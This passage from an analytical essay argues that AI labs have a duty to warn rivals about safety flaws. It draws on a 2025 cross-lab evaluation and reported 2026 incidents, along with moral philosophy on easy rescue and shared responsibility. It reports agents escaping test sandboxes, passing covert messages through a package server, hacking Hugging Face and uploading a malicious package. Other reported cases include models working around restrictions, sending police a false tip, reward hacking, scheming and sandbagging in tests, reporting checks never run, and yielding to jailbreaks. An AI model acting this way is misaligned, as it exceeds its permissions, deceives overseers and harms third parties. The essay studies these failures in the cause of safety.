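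A second test is more useful for judging whether rivals share a hazard. OpenAI told the models to act as a maths tutor and not to give away answers, then tried to persuade them to break these instructions. Several prompts worked on at least five of the seven models compared. The most successful, a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor, worked on all but one. Other weaknesses varied by model, with Sonnet 4 tending to accept a claim that the rules had changed midway and o3 more easily swayed by appeals to authority or kindness.

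The hallucination tests measured how often models made confident false statements, which a model can avoid by declining to answer. OpenAI disabled web browsing to make the tests hard, and the Claude models declined as much as 70% of the time. On one quiz of short factual questions, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the music questions and Opus 4 refused 62%, while both refused a third of the history questions. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, so they gave more correct answers but also many more false ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models. With browsing allowed, the models got nearly everything right.

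OpenAI tested for scheming, which covers lying, deliberate underperformance and cheating, by running 13 scenarios 100 times each. It built them with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on schemed more. OpenAI saw almost no difference overall between the two companies' models, even though it had designed nearly all the scenarios to make its own smaller reasoning models fail.

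These comparisons are rough. Each company knew its own models better, and Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to score the transcripts, which could have biased the results. Its test format also departed from OpenAI's recommended practice and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. The exercise had modest value as a way to tell a competitor something new. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings about OpenAI's models broadly matched its existing research priorities, though it learned from some of the unusual scenarios. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before the results came out. A finding about a model that millions of people already use can speed up a repair, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

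The two companies could have run many of these tests without each other's consent, using ordinary customer accounts. Lynch and colleagues made their 2026 case studies public. Anthropic has also released Petri, an auditing tool that anyone can run, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists along with the 2025 exercise. By consenting, each company relaxed safeguards for the other's tests and agreed to let a competitor publish unflattering results about its products. The cooperation had limits even in 2025, when Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access after the tests in a separate dispute, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

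### The second round that fell through

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this in September. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language summary of that report, the agreement would be legally binding, and each company would use the API to search the other's models for weaknesses and possible dangers. It would cover commercial models but not unreleased ones, and each side would promise not to keep the other's data.

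OpenAI and Anthropic drafted contracts but dropped the deal, for reasons that are not public. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests several. Testing a rival's model exposes its weak points, and the tester could use the answers it collects for adversarial distillation, which means training a model on another company's outputs without permission to copy its abilities. Liability may also have been a concern. Elon Musk, commenting on the general idea, said that a lab would face "enormous" liability if it shipped a model after a rival had raised a red flag. Ehsan infers that the first company to accept such testing creates a paper trail that its competitors avoid, so the arrangement could hardly remain voluntary.

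The concern about trade secrets is weaker than Ehsan suggests. Under the reported terms, each side would have seen only what a paying customer could see, and the ban on keeping data addressed copying. The liability argument is stronger, because a written warning is evidence of what a company knew, regardless of who sent it or how they got the information. If company lawyers reason this way, some labs will be reluctant to receive warnings as well as to send them. But liability cannot be an absolute bar, since the 2025 exercise took place without any rule requiring it, and both companies published lists of each other's failures.

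Even under a signed agreement, testing would have come after release, which was the pilot's main limitation. No frontier lab is publicly known to have tested a competitor's model before release, when the results could still change what the competitor does.

### What passes through the Forum

Labs share information privately mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or computer security that might come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

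The mention of safety protocols suggests that members sometimes pass on a method as well as a warning, which the agreement's three categories do not require. The Forum's update names no hazard, sender or recipient. It also does not give the number of reports or how long members took to send them, so it is unclear whether they exchange jailbreaks every week or did so a few times in a year.

The Forum also said it planned a voluntary pilot for sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier labs. This would help close the gap left by xAI's absence from the arrangement, although the Forum did not say which companies it had in mind.

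The best-documented private information sharing between labs concerns a commercial threat. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. It said it was sharing technical indicators of such campaigns with other labs. In April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were pooling information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, though doubts about antitrust law limited what they shared.

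The companies have good reason to cooperate. Someone who wants to copy several leading models may spread the work across thousands of accounts at different companies, so that each company sees only part of the pattern. Pooled data can expose a network that no single lab would have noticed. The labs also cite safety, arguing that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. This argument has some merit, especially where the abilities concern weapons or hacking. But each company also loses money when a competitor copies its model, so it would have reason to join this exchange even if it cared nothing for safety. The exchange therefore shows that rivals can set up a working channel quickly when their interests coincide, but it gives little evidence of how they behave when a warning would only hurt the company that sends it.

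### Agents that left their test environments

The incidents of 2026 are a harder test because the danger arose in the labs' own models. Fortune's first report, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), appeared on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked into Hugging Face. Five weeks later, OpenAI released a detailed timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

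On May 12, during a training run, an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the agents' isolated computers. Other agents began using Artifactory as a message board and found ways to reach the internet through it. By July 4 they had overloaded the service. OpenAI's security team blocked one route and had rebuilt the service by July 8, and testing resumed. The agents set up a new message board the same day.

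Many of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for answers on other companies' systems. On July 10 an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had exposed on the internet. Over the next two days agents combined these with previously unknown software flaws to take over parts of the company's servers. Some agents objected and refused to take part. Others set their doubts aside when another agent told them to go ahead.

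OpenAI traced the behaviour to four misalignment patterns: reward hacking, persistence with apparently impossible tasks, unauthorised communication between agents, and a tendency for agents to adopt one another's goals. None of these is obviously specific to OpenAI, and the company wrote that the risks would require the attention of the whole industry, so by its own account other labs were likely to face them too.

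OpenAI does not list rival labs among those it says it notified. It told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about one of the flaws by July 8. That notice could protect competitors indirectly, since a fix would reach every customer, but it would not tell them that their agents might be passing notes. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the next day its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and went public on July 21. A separate warning to competitors after the investigators made that connection would have given them perhaps a day's extra notice.

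The delay that mattered came before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's teams had noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. But the managers who dealt with the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. A lab cannot warn its rivals about a danger that its own managers have not recognised, so any duty to warn must include a duty to report such observations to someone who can act on them. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who may stop a run. The published outline of those rules concerns people inside the company.

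OpenAI's announcement prompted a search at Anthropic, which began on July 23, two days after the announcement. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The earliest incident it found dated from April, and it published the incidents on July 30, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If OpenAI or the Forum sent Anthropic a private warning before July 21, it evidently did not prompt such a search. A warning in late May could not have prevented the April incident, but Anthropic could have found it about two months sooner.

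Anthropic kept looking for such cases after July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four, all in evaluations that the same outside partner had built. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software that programmers install. Anthropic says it notified all the affected parties. It also published evidence that competitors could use, including a full transcript of one incident and the finding that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to escape and alerts a person.

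In October 2026 Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

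No public account of the July incidents or the October report shows either company telling a rival lab before it told the public.

### Which findings labs share

In the cases recorded here, most private warnings between labs concern outsiders who attack or copy models, as with the 2024 jailbreaks, the Forum's jailbreak repositories and the data on distillation. When a model has misbehaved without an attacker, competitors have apparently learned of it from published reports or found similar behaviour by testing models already on sale. The cryptography findings of December 2026 went first to the US government.

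Self-interest explains part of the pattern. A lab that reports a network of fraudulent accounts can expect useful data in return, while a lab that reports deception in its own model risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. Security offers a more innocent explanation. Labs have reason to send a working jailbreak privately because attackers could use it, but an account of agents leaving notes for each other helps attackers much less. Labs can publish most misalignment findings safely, and publication reaches developers that belong to no forum. OpenAI's August report probably taught its competitors more than a confidential notice would have, but relying on publication meant they had to wait three months after the first internal sighting for the full explanation.

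Attacks and flaws also overlap. Every jailbreak exploits a weakness in the model, and Anthropic's 2024 warning described a weakness in Claude. There seems to be no recorded case of a lab telling its rivals, privately and early, that a model it has not released has learned to do something dangerous of its own accord.

Even that conclusion is tentative, because secrecy hides the evidence that could overturn it. If a Forum member had warned the others in June about agents escaping their test environments, the warning would have been confidential and left no public trace. The "covered information" that the Forum says members have shared could include reports on dangerous autonomy. Anthropic's timing in July counts against an early warning in one case, but it is not evidence about the rest of the year.

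Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators may publish as well, out of concern for trade secrets. Some control is reasonable where a report would expose a working attack. But it would reveal no attack or trade secret to state how many reports members had sent through the Forum in each category, how many concerned flaws in the sender's own models, and how long after discovery the sender had passed them on.

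## The duty of easy rescue as a reason to warn rivals

Most people believe that anyone who can prevent a grave harm with little sacrifice ought to do so. Philosophers call this the duty of easy rescue. It applies even between strangers who have made no agreement, so it would bind labs whether or not they belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

### How much the duty asks

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) gives the standard example of the duty of easy rescue. The paper argues that people in rich countries should do far more to relieve famine in Bengal. In the example, a man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning, and he ought to wade in even though it will muddy his clothes. Singer uses this to illustrate a principle that he states in two versions. The strong version requires people to prevent bad things whenever they can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of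 comparable moral importance". The moderate version requires them to prevent only very bad things, and only when they would sacrifice nothing morally significant.

The strong version of Singer's principle requires a well-off person to keep giving until another gift would cause as much suffering as it relieved. Singer believes this version is correct, and offered the moderate one to show that even a cautious reader would have to live very differently. In a later postscript he admitted that the moderate version is too easy to escape, since people can insist that dressing fashionably matters morally. A company could also escape it by calling its market share morally significant.

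T. M. Scanlon defends a principle of rescue under which it is wrong to let something very bad happen when a slight or even moderate sacrifice would prevent it. Scanlon limits the size of the sacrifice, whereas Singer's strong version lets it grow with the harm at stake. Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues (2017), in *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health*, combine the two ideas. They hold that a person must act if the cost is small enough to be "reasonably bearable" and the benefit to others is large by comparison. Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020), in *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, apply this rule to institutions and count a cost as bearable if it does not seriously threaten the institution's main purpose. The combined rule demands less than Singer's strong version or Scanlon's principle, so people who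 find those too demanding could still accept a duty to warn based on it.

Scanlon also holds that someone who could save another person a great deal of time and effort by telling them something should do so, even if the other person is in no desperate need, unless there is a compelling reason not to. Liao, in a 2002 review of Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*, objects that this turns kindness into obligation. A very rich man could buy a stranger a yacht without noticing the expense, but he does nothing wrong if he doesn't. The objection is persuasive for rival labs. A lab may keep a finding to itself if sharing it would only spare a competitor's engineers some work, because a duty of rescue applies only when people are in danger.

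### Whether a company can have such a duty

Milton Friedman and other defenders of shareholder primacy hold that managers act on behalf of a company's owners, so a manager who gives company resources to good causes is being generous with other people's money. Mejia (2021), in *Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals*, accepts that managers act for owners but rejects the conclusion. Nobody can authorise an agent to do what it would be wrong to do oneself, so managers should ask what moral shareholders would want. Managers may leave ordinary charity to shareholders, who can choose their own causes and give their own money. In Mejia's example of a rescue, thousands will die after an earthquake unless they receive blood that only one profitable multinational can deliver, at little cost to the company. No shareholder could deliver it alone, so the managers must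 do it for them.

The duty is strict in that example because the victims face grave consequences, the sacrifice is minor, and the company is both able to help and uniquely placed to do so. As these features weaken, Mejia argues, managers gain discretion over whether to help on a given occasion, and eventually the duty disappears. A safety-critical finding fits this reasoning better than most corporate giving does, because shareholders can donate to famine relief themselves but cannot warn a rival lab about a flaw they have never heard of.

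Thomas Dunfee made an earlier case for corporate rescue in *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes Have Special Obligations?* (2006), with drug companies and the AIDS pandemic in sub-Saharan Africa in mind. He argued that such firms should spend at least the largest of four sums: what the firm spent on social initiatives in the latest year, its five-year trend, the average for its industry and the national average. A firm in financial trouble may spend less. This formula suits drug donations, which cost more as the number of patients grows, but it suits warnings badly, because a warning costs little to produce and the lab's main loss may be an advantage over a competitor.

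Knowledge at Wharton reported a talk in which the ethicist Nien-hê Hsieh used Scanlon's principle to defend drug companies' AIDS programmes. Hsieh thought companies could live with a duty of rescue because it has a built-in limit and leaves the purpose of the business unchanged. An audience member objected that firms "are not passers-by". Labs certainly aren't, since they may have helped create the danger, but having helped create it would be a separate and possibly stronger ground for a duty. Wolitz (2019), in *A Corporate Duty to Rescue*, makes a similar point about drug prices, arguing that relying on a duty of rescue can obscure what a company has done wrong because the duty assigns responsibility to whoever can help now. She also concludes that the law leaves managers free to carry out rescues, though she finds it unclear what the duty demands of drug companies.

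### The argument for warning

Applied to a shared hazard, the argument runs as follows.

1. A flaw in a rival's model exposes people to grave harm.
2. A warning to the rival would make that harm considerably less likely.
3. The lab that found the flaw can give the warning at small cost.
4. Anyone who can make grave harm to other people considerably less likely at small cost ought to do so.
5. So the lab that found the flaw ought to warn the rival.

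Like the lorry driver at the collapsed bridge, the lab owes this duty to the people at risk, and warns the rival only to protect them. Koplin and colleagues point out that someone who sees a hit-and-run must call an ambulance, even though the paramedics will do the saving. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* (Nix, 2026) discusses Jeremy Bentham's example of a bystander who knows that gunpowder lies scattered about a room and lets a man walk in with a lighted candle without warning him. That man endangers himself, whereas a rival lab is more like a man who carries the candle into a room full of other people.

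The finder therefore cannot excuse its silence by saying that the rival competes aggressively or has behaved badly, because the people at risk have done nothing to lose their claim to help. It also follows that the finder has to tell the rival only what would protect those people, and may use another route if that would protect them better.

### What a warning is worth

A lab can rarely be confident that a flaw in its own model will lead to disaster in someone else's. Suppose it thinks a rival's model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and that a warning would halve that chance. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 ÷ 1,000, or ten, without the warning and five with it, so the warning saves five lives in expectation. In the rough formula for sharing, *p* × *H* is ten deaths and *q* is one half.

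Suppose a briefing takes a few engineers and a lawyer a week and costs $50,000. Sharing the full method for fixing the flaw would prevent eight of the ten expected deaths instead of five, but would cost the lab $300 million in lost lead. The table shows the result for these invented figures and for a disaster ten times as likely.

| Chance of disaster | What the lab gives | Expected deaths prevented | Cost to the lab | Cost per expected life |
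|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Briefing | 5 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Method as well | 3 more | $300 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | Briefing | 50 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | Method as well | 30 more | $300 million | $10 million |

The US Department of Transportation has valued a prevented death at a little over $13 million when judging safety rules. By that standard, sending the briefing would be worthwhile even if the chance of disaster were one in a million, but giving away the method is worthwhile only at the higher risk. So a lab can know that it should send a briefing without a good estimate of the danger, but it needs one to decide whether to give away its method.

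Nix would deny that warning a rival lab is an easy rescue. He holds that the duty applies only when it is virtually certain that helping will benefit the person in danger and put little burden on them or the rescuer. Nix writes about brain scans of healthy volunteers, in which researchers sometimes notice signs of disease. In one study of 1,000 scans, radiologists found all 21 serious lesions but also raised 158 false alarms, which could lead to needless worry and tests for the volunteers. Koplin and colleagues, to whom Nix is responding, multiply the benefit by its probability instead of requiring certainty.

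Their approach is better for warnings. Bentham's man with the candle might well have crossed the room unharmed, but nobody would accept that as an excuse for letting him go in. False alarms are still a fair concern, because a lab that receives too many will stop reading them. The finder can prevent some by first trying its test on the rival's public models, as Anthropic and Microsoft did with their jailbreaks in 2024. Koplin and colleagues argue that institutions must sometimes look for such findings and disclose them, provided that looking is not too burdensome.

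Singer leans towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, so it is natural for him to add up expected lives. Scanlon asks what each affected person could reasonably object to. If the disaster could strike anyone in a country of 300 million, the warning would lower each person's risk by only one in 60 million, which seems like weak grounds for complaint. But if the disaster happened, each of its 10,000 victims could have complained that a week's work might have saved them. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about whether to judge such complaints before or after the event. The approach probably supports the warning either way, because the cost to each shareholder of a large company is tiny too.

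A warning does no good if the rival already knows about the flaw or ignores the message. Singer accepts, in his postscript, that people have no duty to give aid that is unlikely to work. Such doubts usually reduce the value of a warning without eliminating it. If there is an even chance that the rival already knows and, if it doesn't, an even chance that it would ignore the warning, the expected number of lives saved falls from five to one and a quarter, at $40,000 each. The finder can usually learn whether the rival knows only by asking, which itself serves as a warning. A rival that has ignored several warnings gives the finder less reason to send another. But the people at risk still have their claim, so the finder should look for someone else who can act, such as a regulator.

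### What the finder gives up

A company may dispute that a briefing costs only $50,000. Telling a rival that a common training method produces deceptive models may save the rival months of investigation, and the company has to admit that its own model had the flaw. These are real disadvantages, but the company can limit them by sending the warning without the method. The admission would also be less embarrassing if several labs made such reports regularly.

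How much the loss of a lead should count depends on the version of the duty. From an impartial point of view, much of the loss is only a transfer, because customers who leave one lab take their money to another. If nine tenths of the $300 million in the example moved to the rival, the net cost per expected life would fall from $100 million to $10 million. Singer's strong version might then require the lab to hand over the method even at the lower risk, unless that would discourage labs from developing such methods.

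Under the rule that Giubilini and colleagues defend, the whole amount counts, because the rule concerns what the rescuer has to bear. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could bear a loss of $300 million without endangering its main purpose. But at the lower risk, the benefit is not large compared with that loss, so the company may keep the method. A young lab with one product might be unable to bear the loss. The rule therefore requires more of rich labs than of struggling ones, much as Dunfee excuses firms in financial trouble.

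### Other people who could act

The rival built the model, profits from it and employs its own safety staff, so the finder might say that dealing with the danger is the rival's responsibility. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, the political philosopher David Miller imagines a bystander who sees a swimmer in trouble and alerts the lifeguard. The lifeguard says he will finish his lunch first, so the bystander swims out instead. Miller thinks only the lifeguard had a duty of justice, which the swimmer could claim as a right and others could enforce. The bystander acted on a weaker, humanitarian duty and can ask the lifeguard to cover any costs.

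A lab that warns its rival is like a bystander who alerts a lifeguard, while a lab that hands over its full method is more like a bystander who swims out. The rival is responsible for its own model, which is a good reason for the lab that found the flaw to stop after the warning, but not a reason to withhold it. If the rival tries to repair the flaw and can't, it is like a lifeguard who can't swim, and the lab that found the flaw has more reason to supply the method.

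Miller also doubts that the strict duty of rescue extends to people at a distance. He thinks it normally arises when rescuer and victim meet, partly because usually only someone nearby can help, and partly because a duty to help distant people could leave the rescuer little freedom. A lab will probably never meet the people its rival's model might harm. But Miller allows exceptions, such as when the operator of the only drone in an area sees someone in danger through its camera. The only lab that knows about a flaw is in much the same position. Even if Miller rejected the comparison, he would grant that the lab has a reason to warn, though not one that the potential victims could enforce. Singer, by contrast, denies that distance makes any moral difference.

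The comparison with the drone fails if other labs or outside testers also know about the flaw. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development by sharing electronic health records?* (2022) describes a rule of rescue that binds someone only if nobody else is more capable of helping, and Mejia's strictest duties apply only to a company that is uniquely placed to help. Singer holds that the duty to save a child from a pond is no weaker when other people are standing around watching. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because he accepts that help already given, or reliably expected, reduces what remains to be done.

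Labs keep many findings confidential, so each can only guess whether another has made the same discovery. If two labs each assume that the other has warned a rival, the rival hears nothing, whereas if both send a warning, they waste a few days' work in total. A lab that finds a flaw should therefore warn the rival unless the flaw is public or the lab knows that the rival has heard. Whether a lab must keep doing this when other labs never do is a question of fairness, which matters more for sharing methods than for giving briefings.

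### Rescues that add up

A frontier lab may make many safety-critical findings in a year, so even if each warning is a small burden, the total can become large. This is a form of the demandingness objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* presents as a complaint against views that require people to bring about the best outcome however much they must sacrifice. Singer accepts that morality is very demanding. Barry and Øverland (2012) disagree, arguing in *How Much for the Child?* that people must ordinarily make only a moderate sacrifice even to save a child dying in front of them. Scanlon's principle also takes account of what the rescuer has already given.

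The total cost of warnings would stay modest. If a lab made 200 relevant findings in a year and spent $50,000 on a briefing for each, it would spend $10 million, and a permanent channel with standard forms would reduce that. Hsieh advised companies to rank claims on their help and meet the most pressing first. A lab could do the same by giving full briefings on the most serious findings and sending a one-page note about the rest. But a lab that gave away every safety method it developed could lose any lead those methods gave it, so even Scanlon's principle would limit how much it had to share. The lab could adapt Dunfee's idea of a minimum budget and set aside some staff each year to help other developers with repairs.

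### Where the rescue stops being easy

The argument is strongest in case A, where the model reports checks it never ran. The fix is simple and reveals little, so the lab should share it along with the warning. The premise most open to doubt is that the harm is grave. A false report about a check on a holiday itinerary is a nuisance, but one about drug-dosing software could kill someone. Koplin and colleagues do not limit the duty to imminent danger of death, and when sharing requires so little of the lab, a fairly small expected harm is enough.

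In case B, the jailbreak class for biological weapons, warning rivals would burden the lab very little but could lead to other people's deaths. If a precise warning has a 2% chance of leaking, and a leak would add a 5% chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths from leaks is 0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000, or ten, compared with the five that the warning would prevent. No version of the duty requires a rescue that endangers more people than it saves. Nix's condition that help must hardly burden the people in danger is too strict as a general rule, but it is relevant here because the warning could harm the people it is meant to protect.

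The lab still has easy options in case B. It could send the precise warning to two named people at the rival. If that cut the chance of a leak to 0.2%, the expected toll from leaks would fall to one death, and the warning would be worth sending. If the lab couldn't trust anyone there, it could send a vaguer notice that safeguards against biological misuse are weaker than they look. That notice might prevent only a tenth as many deaths as the precise warning, or half a death in expectation, but it would give an attacker almost no useful information.

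In case C, the unexpected dangerous capability, the premise that warning the rival would reduce the harm is doubtful. The people best able to reduce it are usually those who can prepare defences, such as the operators of vulnerable networks when the danger is a new form of cyberattack. Because the lab owes the duty to the people at risk, it should first tell whoever can protect them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings. Telling a rival could make matters worse by showing it what to aim for. The case for warning a rival is stronger if it is about to release a model that may have the same ability without its staff realising. The rival may then be the only one able to stop the release in time, and privately telling it what to test for could again be an easy rescue.

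## Joint responsibility for a danger the labs create together

Frontier labs compete with the companies they would be warning about a flaw, and that competition is one reason any of them might release a model before testing it properly. If a lab has helped to create the danger in this way, it owes the people at risk more than the duty of easy rescue, which even a bystander with no part in creating the danger would owe them.

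Suppose several tanneries empty their waste into a river, and villagers downstream drink the water. A visiting chemist who discovers that a common tanning agent is poisonous ought to tell someone. A tannery owner who discovers this after years of pouring the agent into the river ought to stop using it and tell the other tanneries. If the owner quietly switched to another agent while the others kept poisoning the water, the villagers could say that the owner had wronged them, which they could hardly say of a chemist who told no one.

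### Why contributors owe more than bystanders

Most moral traditions and legal systems treat the duty not to endanger people as stricter than the duty to help them. Under Singer's strong principle, the difference matters little, but only because that principle already asks so much of bystanders. As a result of the stricter duty, people who create a risk have to spend more to reduce it. British safety law, for instance, requires employers to reduce the risks of their work unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so an employer may have to spend more than the benefit is worth.

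In the earlier invented example, sharing the full method for fixing a flaw cost the finder $300 million. If the chance of disaster were one in 300, sharing the method would prevent about ten more expected deaths than a briefing would, at a cost of $30 million per death prevented. A bystander who valued a prevented death at $13 million could decline to share it. But if a lab that helped create the danger must pay up to three times that value, it has to share the method.

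Those who helped create a danger also have fewer excuses. Miller's bystander could ask the idle lifeguard to cover the costs of the rescue, but someone who had helped push the swimmer in would have little basis for asking to be repaid.

### Four accounts of shared responsibility

Philosophers disagree about how several parties can be responsible for one harm, and the disagreement affects what labs owe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* summarises a 1970 essay in which the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four ways a group can be liable. A whole group may answer for what a few members did, as when a clan answers for one man's crime. Members may share a fault that only some of them turn into harm, as when many people drive home drunk and a few of them hit someone. Every member may contribute to the harm, as in a mob. Or the group itself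 may be at fault, as when a philosophy department promises to supervise a thesis and, after two members leave, nobody agrees to do it.

Rival labs lack a clan's solidarity, and the industry has no common organisation that could break a promise as the department did. The drunk drivers are a better match for labs that release poorly tested models, because a lab whose model has caused no disaster may only have been lucky. But a lucky drunk driver has a reason to stop driving drunk, and not obviously a duty to warn the others. A duty to warn is easier to derive when each lab's conduct adds to the danger from the rest, as in the mob. A lab can accept that duty without feeling guilty about a rival's accident. Hannah Arendt, replying to Feinberg in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), agreed that people can be responsible for things they have not done but cannot be guilty of them.

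Derek Parfit wanted to explain how an act can be wrong when it makes no difference by itself. In one example, two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, so each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, as Spiekermann (2014) recounts in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*. But in a draft paper, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit withdrew this answer, concluding that "we never need to appeal to these effects". If neither assassin knows about the other, each acts wrongly because he has every reason to think that his own shot will shorten the victim's life. On Parfit's earlier view, a lab could be in the wrong simply for taking part in a harmful race, whereas on his later view it has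 to ask how much risk it has reason to think its own conduct adds.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz holds that people are accountable for a harm they intentionally take part in, whatever difference they make to it. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018) describes Kutz's example of an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. The engineer may doubt the company's aims but is complicit by continuing to work with it.

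This principle fits rival labs poorly, because each intends to beat the others and none intends that they all build unsafe models. It fits better inside a lab, where an engineer may help hide a finding that concerns other companies' users, and inside the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have taken on a common project. Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, because people are good at deceiving themselves about their part in things. She proposes asking whether their description of their role is coherent, given what their organisation does. A lab that says it exists to make AI safe for everyone would fail that test if it hid a flaw it believed was endangering its competitors' customers.

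Iris Marion Young developed a fourth account by thinking about sweatshops. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, whoever caused a harm and was at fault is responsible for it. Under the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, even if they are not to blame. A factory owner who mistreats workers is liable, but may be partly right that competitors would undercut anyone who paid more. Young therefore extends responsibility to the retailers and shoppers who keep the process going. Their responsibility is forward-looking, and they can meet it only by acting with others. For the labs, that would mean creating a regular way to warn one another, because an occasional private message would not change the process.

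But Young's reason for setting blame aside is weaker for labs than for shoppers. Millions of people buy clothes, and nobody can trace what one purchase does to a worker abroad. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they watch each other closely. The political theorist Maeve McKeown has refined Young's account with a category that fits labs better, avoidable structural injustice, in which powerful agents could change an unjust arrangement but don't. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) places the injustices of AI benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, in this category.

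Other recent work also extends Young's ideas to AI. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, draws on both Young and the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) uses Young's ideas to argue for spreading AI's benefits more widely, and holds that the more powerful contributors to an unjust system may bear a greater share of the responsibility. Applying these ideas to hidden flaws is a further step, though many specialists would probably accept part of it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

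### From racing to warning

The case for a duty to warn starts from the claim that each lab's pace puts pressure on the others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a real danger that competition will drive the labs into a race to the bottom, whether or not anyone intends it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the race could encourage programmers to loosen restraints on their models. These are predictions, and nobody seems to have measured how many tests one lab drops because another has released a model. The best documentary evidence of this pressure is the clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework on high-risk releases by other developers, which means one lab's carelessness can directly lower another's standards.

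*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence means putting risk reduction second, which makes catastrophe more likely whoever wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to suggest that fear of catastrophe won't stop the racers, because a disaster that would hit all of them equally doesn't affect any one racer's choice. If so, the labs cannot rely on self-interest to reduce this shared danger.

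People who contribute to a danger owe precautions against it. If a tannery owner learns that his tannery and others are poisoning a village's water, he must stop polluting. It seems just as clear that he must tell the other owners what he has learned, since his silence would leave the villagers drinking poison that he helped to make normal. The harm need not be certain. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, criticises Parfit for considering only whether an act causes harm, when most acts raise or lower the risk of it.

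Telling rivals about a known flaw is a reasonable precaution because it burdens a lab much less than delaying a release and doesn't require anyone else's agreement. But it does not replace other precautions. A lab that sets a reckless pace still owes the public a slower one, even if it sends its rivals excellent warnings.

### Case A as a joint harm

In case A, a common training reward leads models to report checks they never ran. If customers combine models from different companies, this danger is directly collective.

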